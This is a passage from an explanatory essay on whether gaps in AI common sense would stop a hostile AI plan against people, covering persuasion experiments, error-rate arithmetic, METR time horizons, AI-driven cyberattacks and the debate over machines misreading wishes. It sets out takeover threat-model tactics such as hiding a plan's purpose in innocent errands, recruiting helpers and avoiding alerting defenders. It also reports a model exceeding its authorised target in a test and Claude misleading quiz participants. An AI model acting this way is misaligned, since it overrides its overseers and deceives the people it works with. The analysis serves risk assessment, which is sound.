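The listeners in the persuasion experiments had agreed to spend several minutes reading a stranger's arguments, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. People who suspected that a machine was working against them might stop reading, ask a friend for advice, or listen only to people they already knew.

Knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from being persuaded. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four, and those who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards its side, though a very good argument may have been what made them suspect a machine. These results also may not apply to people who have been told that the AI is trying to rob them.

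The quiz comes closest to testing wary people. Participants knew that their partner's advice "may or may not be helpful", and a wrong answer cost them money. When Claude tried to mislead them, it still succeeded nearly half the time, although they trusted it less as the quiz went on. They couldn't share their experiences with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a warning would have spread.

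The shop trials had the opposite bias. Anthropic's employees and the reporters set out to fool the agent for fun, with no fear of losing a job or facing the police. Most ordinary customers would just have bought a drink. But people trying to stop a hostile agent would have a much stronger motive than the pranksters, and some would know how such systems work.

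## Would the remaining gaps stop a plan against people?

AI systems in late 2026 have a good deal of common sense, but it has gaps. The objection succeeds only if a planner with such gaps would fail once people tried to stop it. That depends on how many of its mistakes would ruin the plan, how many it notices in time, and how often it can try again.

### One long plan or many short attempts

If a plan has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the planner gains no common sense but catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the risk per step falls to 0.1% and the plan works about 90% of the time.

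A planner that can start again needs even less. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For example, a fraudster who fools one person in twenty will probably fool at least one by phoning fifty.

Both calculations assume that errors and attempts are independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster, as they did on Humanity's First Exam, and clustering makes a long plan more likely to work. Suppose one plan in ten relies on reasoning the planner is bad at and has a 10% risk of a fatal error at each step, while the other nine have no such risk. The average risk is still 1% per step, but about 90% of plans work instead of 37%.

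Repeated attempts help less when failures cluster, meaning that they share a cause. If there is a 5% chance that a bank's computers have a certain flaw, and all 50 attempts rely on that flaw, the chance that any of them succeeds is 5%. Clustering also makes errors harder to repair, because a planner that overlooked something once will probably overlook it again when it checks. If the planner never notices half of its fatal errors and catches nine in ten of the rest, the 100-step plan works about 58% of the time.

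Failures can also alert the defenders. The table shows how the 92% changes if the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure makes the next attempt harder.

| Effect of each failure on the next attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Cuts its chance by a tenth | 40% |
| Halves its chance | 10% |

In the last case, even a thousand attempts would leave the chance at about 10%. A planner can avoid this by making all its attempts at once, or by picking victims who don't talk to one another. Defenders can help most by reporting failed attempts quickly.

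Average error rates are also a poor guide to whether a plan will work when an opponent is looking for its weakest step. If 99 steps each have a 0.1% chance of failing, and one step works only half the time because an opponent knows about it, the plan works 45% of the time. Making the other 99 steps perfect would raise that only to 50%. KataGo lost nearly every game to an adversary that had found such a weakness, but the adversary had a copy of KataGo to practise on. People who discover a plan halfway through may not have time to find its weak step.

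### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how far a model gets before its mistakes make it fail. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed experts on a collection of software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to models.

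In March 2025, the longest tasks that leading AI models could complete took a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the measurements to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

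The trend is more certain than the horizon estimates themselves. There are few very long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long people take could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

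A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI systems can complete does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

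Toby Ord suggested a simple way to turn a horizon into an error rate in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that a model is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work. For a model with a horizon of 27 hours, to take an example, the chance of finishing a task of t hours would then be:

P = 0.5^(t / 27)

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
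|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 90% |
| 9 hours | 79% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 1.6% |

If an AI system has a 1.6% chance of completing a month-long project, 50 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of producing at least one success. If the doubling continued, a single attempt would have a 50% chance in about nine months.

METR's tasks are more forgiving than a contest with people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are scored automatically and that a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. The tasks also involve no other people or agents, so nobody is trying to make the model fail. When METR added tasks that call for judgement, the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the tests the models designed for possible use in its research useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows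 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model of a year earlier was clearly below it.

AI models also fell short in a test of ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

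In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, tries to measure the gap. Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes when the tasks come from OpenAI's staff, and about nine minutes when they come from Google's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

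The sixteen-minute figure doesn't rule out a serious plan, because it comes from research work, much of it messy. In METR's results, models do much better when an answer can be checked than when a task calls for judgement. A planner that knew its own strengths could build a long plan mostly out of checkable steps, such as breaking into a computer system, and its average success rate would then understate the danger.

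### Speed, numbers and persistence

A burglar who doesn't know which houses are unlocked can still get in by trying every door in town. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 worked somewhat like this. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software that security testers wrote to probe defences, often running it on cheap open models.

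The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could have had the same abilities without the tools. The agents were simply faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. For example, an agent can find a misplaced access key in minutes, even if nobody has noticed it for years.

For this kind of plan, premise 3 looks false. The attacks needed hardly any lateral thinking and no understanding of the victims as people. However, human criminals and governments were behind the attacks and could supply common sense where the agents lacked it. The agency also says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. And the agents were noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least until somebody builds stealthier ones. If most companies had been watching closely, the numbers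 would have been closer to the bottom row of the table of failed attempts than to the top row.

The finding that AI attacks were not novel may already need qualifying. A week later the agency published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Designers of such tests usually plant a flaw for the attacker to find, but they planted none in this one, so the models had to find their own way in. This was a test rather than a real attack, but the result makes it risky to assume that AI attackers will keep to familiar methods.

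#### Human helpers

An AI system can also rely on people's common sense. Luna, the AI agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, hired staff, who can tell it if far too many candles arrive. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argues that an AI system with only human-level intelligence could pay or persuade people to do physical tasks for it, while millions of copies of it divided up the work.

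A helper who knows enough to spot a silly step in a hostile AI's plan may also know enough to see what the plan is for. The AI can hide its purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking errands, but then no helper sees the whole plan, so none can warn that it won't work. Criminal gangs solve this problem by recruiting people who share their aims. An AI could do the same if it found such people, or if such people had set it to work.

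### What the defenders have

In most stories about an AI system out-planning people, the people have no AI of their own. The cognitive neuroscientist Tony Prescott argued in 2014, in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, that a hostile system would have to outwit people working with all the AI loyal to them, and that people and AI together would beat either alone. His example was chess, where teams of a person and a computer were then said to be the best players in the world.

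The example is out of date, because chess engines are now so strong that a human partner rarely adds much. Prescott's argument doesn't need it, because if the defenders' machines are as good as the attacker's, it doesn't matter much whether people improve them. It matters more whether those machines really act in the defenders' interest, and whether they share the attacker's blind spots, as closely related models tend to.

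Defenders are already using AI to repair their systems. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports his figure of more than a thousand flaws fixed in a single month by the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system. Still, another senior official at the agency expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Even if a developer fixes a flaw in a day, thousands of organisations then have to install the repair, and an attacker can still exploit the flaw in any that haven't.

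Work in the physical world takes longer than work on a computer. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, argues that a million copies of an AI system, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation can't entirely replace the test, because a supplier might have given the wrong specifications for a part. A reader replied that engineers get skyscrapers right without first building several that fall down. Both have a point, because a plan needs few tests if it relies on well-understood engineering but probably needs many if it relies on a new weapon.

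Suppose a plan takes 30 days of thinking and 60 days of building and deliveries. Thinking 100 times faster shortens it from 90 days to just over 60, which still gives the defenders two months to notice something.

Lee also argues that much useful knowledge is scattered through organisations, partly in the heads of workers who couldn't put it into words. An AI system would have to ask for it, and a company would probably warn its staff if a stranger began asking them oddly specific questions. Another reader doubted this, since large organisations still fall for fraudulent emails. Lee adds that people trust friends and people they meet face to face, so a machine with no friends starts at a disadvantage. The persuasion experiments suggest that this disadvantage is smaller than he thinks when the listener has no reason to be suspicious, but they provide little evidence about requests that could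 get the listener fired.

#### Human disorder

Adam Elkus goes further in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out, and Elkus thinks other people are its greatest source. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, he relied on informants, spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Cut off from events, he could not tell how wrong his picture was. A machine that works through intermediaries would depend on them in the same way.

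People also cheat machines. Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. A machine that learned about people from the internet would learn partly from fake users and fake clicks, many produced by other machines. This fits what happened to Claudius, which treated an election that never took place as real.

Elkus admits that none of this refutes the possibility of disaster. His examples also apply to human defenders. He notes that American public health agencies failed to persuade much of the public to wear masks during the pandemic. If that kind of resistance would hinder a machine that needed everyone's cooperation, it would also hinder a government that needed everyone to unplug something. An attacker who only has to cause damage needs less cooperation than either. A failed plan can also be disastrous for the other side. Putin's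 plan for a quick victory failed, but the war still killed enormous numbers of people.

Friction limits a plan far more when it depends on many people over a long time. A plan to govern a country through manipulated officials needs thousands of people to behave as expected for years, while a plan to steal money and copy some files can be finished before any misunderstandings arise.

### Would a clever machine misread our wishes?

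Some writers are reassured by the idea that a machine clever enough to outwit people would have plenty of common sense. They are responding to stories in which a powerful system takes an instruction too literally. In one, its owners ask it to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked this story in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The machine would have to understand people well enough to overcome their resistance, yet treat its conclusion as beyond doubt when everything it knew about what they mean by happiness contradicted it. Loosemore argued that a machine that reasoned so badly would make the same kind of mistake everywhere else and would never become powerful.

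The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He treats working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. In a 2019 article for The New York Times, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considered a hypothetical climate-control AI that decides to restore the atmosphere by getting rid of people. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see what was wrong with that.

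Rob Bensinger's reply in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) accepts that a very intelligent system would work out what its makers had meant. But this knowledge changes what it does only if it already has the goal of doing what they meant, and the makers have to get that goal right first. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) that a program contains no separate, reasonable spirit that will read its instructions and correct the foolish ones, though people tend to imagine one. Yudkowsky also often compares training with evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who understand this still use contraception.

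Understanding what someone wants is useful for working against them as well as for serving them. An embezzling accountant, for example, knows exactly what the employer wants, and that knowledge makes the theft easier to hide.

One part of Bensinger's argument has weakened since 2013. He expected programmers to have to specify the goal before the machine could understand it. Language models learn a great deal from text about what people mean before developers train them to act as assistants, so developers can build on that understanding. This makes it easier to train for the right goal, but doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt it.

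OpenAI has tested something close to this difference between knowing and complying. The test, partly inspired by an incident involving the model-sharing website Hugging Face, gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. Sol was capable enough to understand what a target is, so its failures probably didn't come from misreading the request. Astra's score shows that training can produce much better behaviour, at least in situations like the test. OpenAI had also worked on alignment, meaning getting a model to act as people intend, so the improvement shouldn't be credited to intelligence alone.

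Loosemore, Pinker and Mitchell are probably right that a machine able to out-plan people in general would seldom misread a simple request. But their argument depends on the machine having common sense, so someone who says that AI is harmless because it will never have common sense can't also rely on that argument. A machine could also be skilled enough at hacking to do serious damage but have too little common sense to see that nobody wanted that damage.
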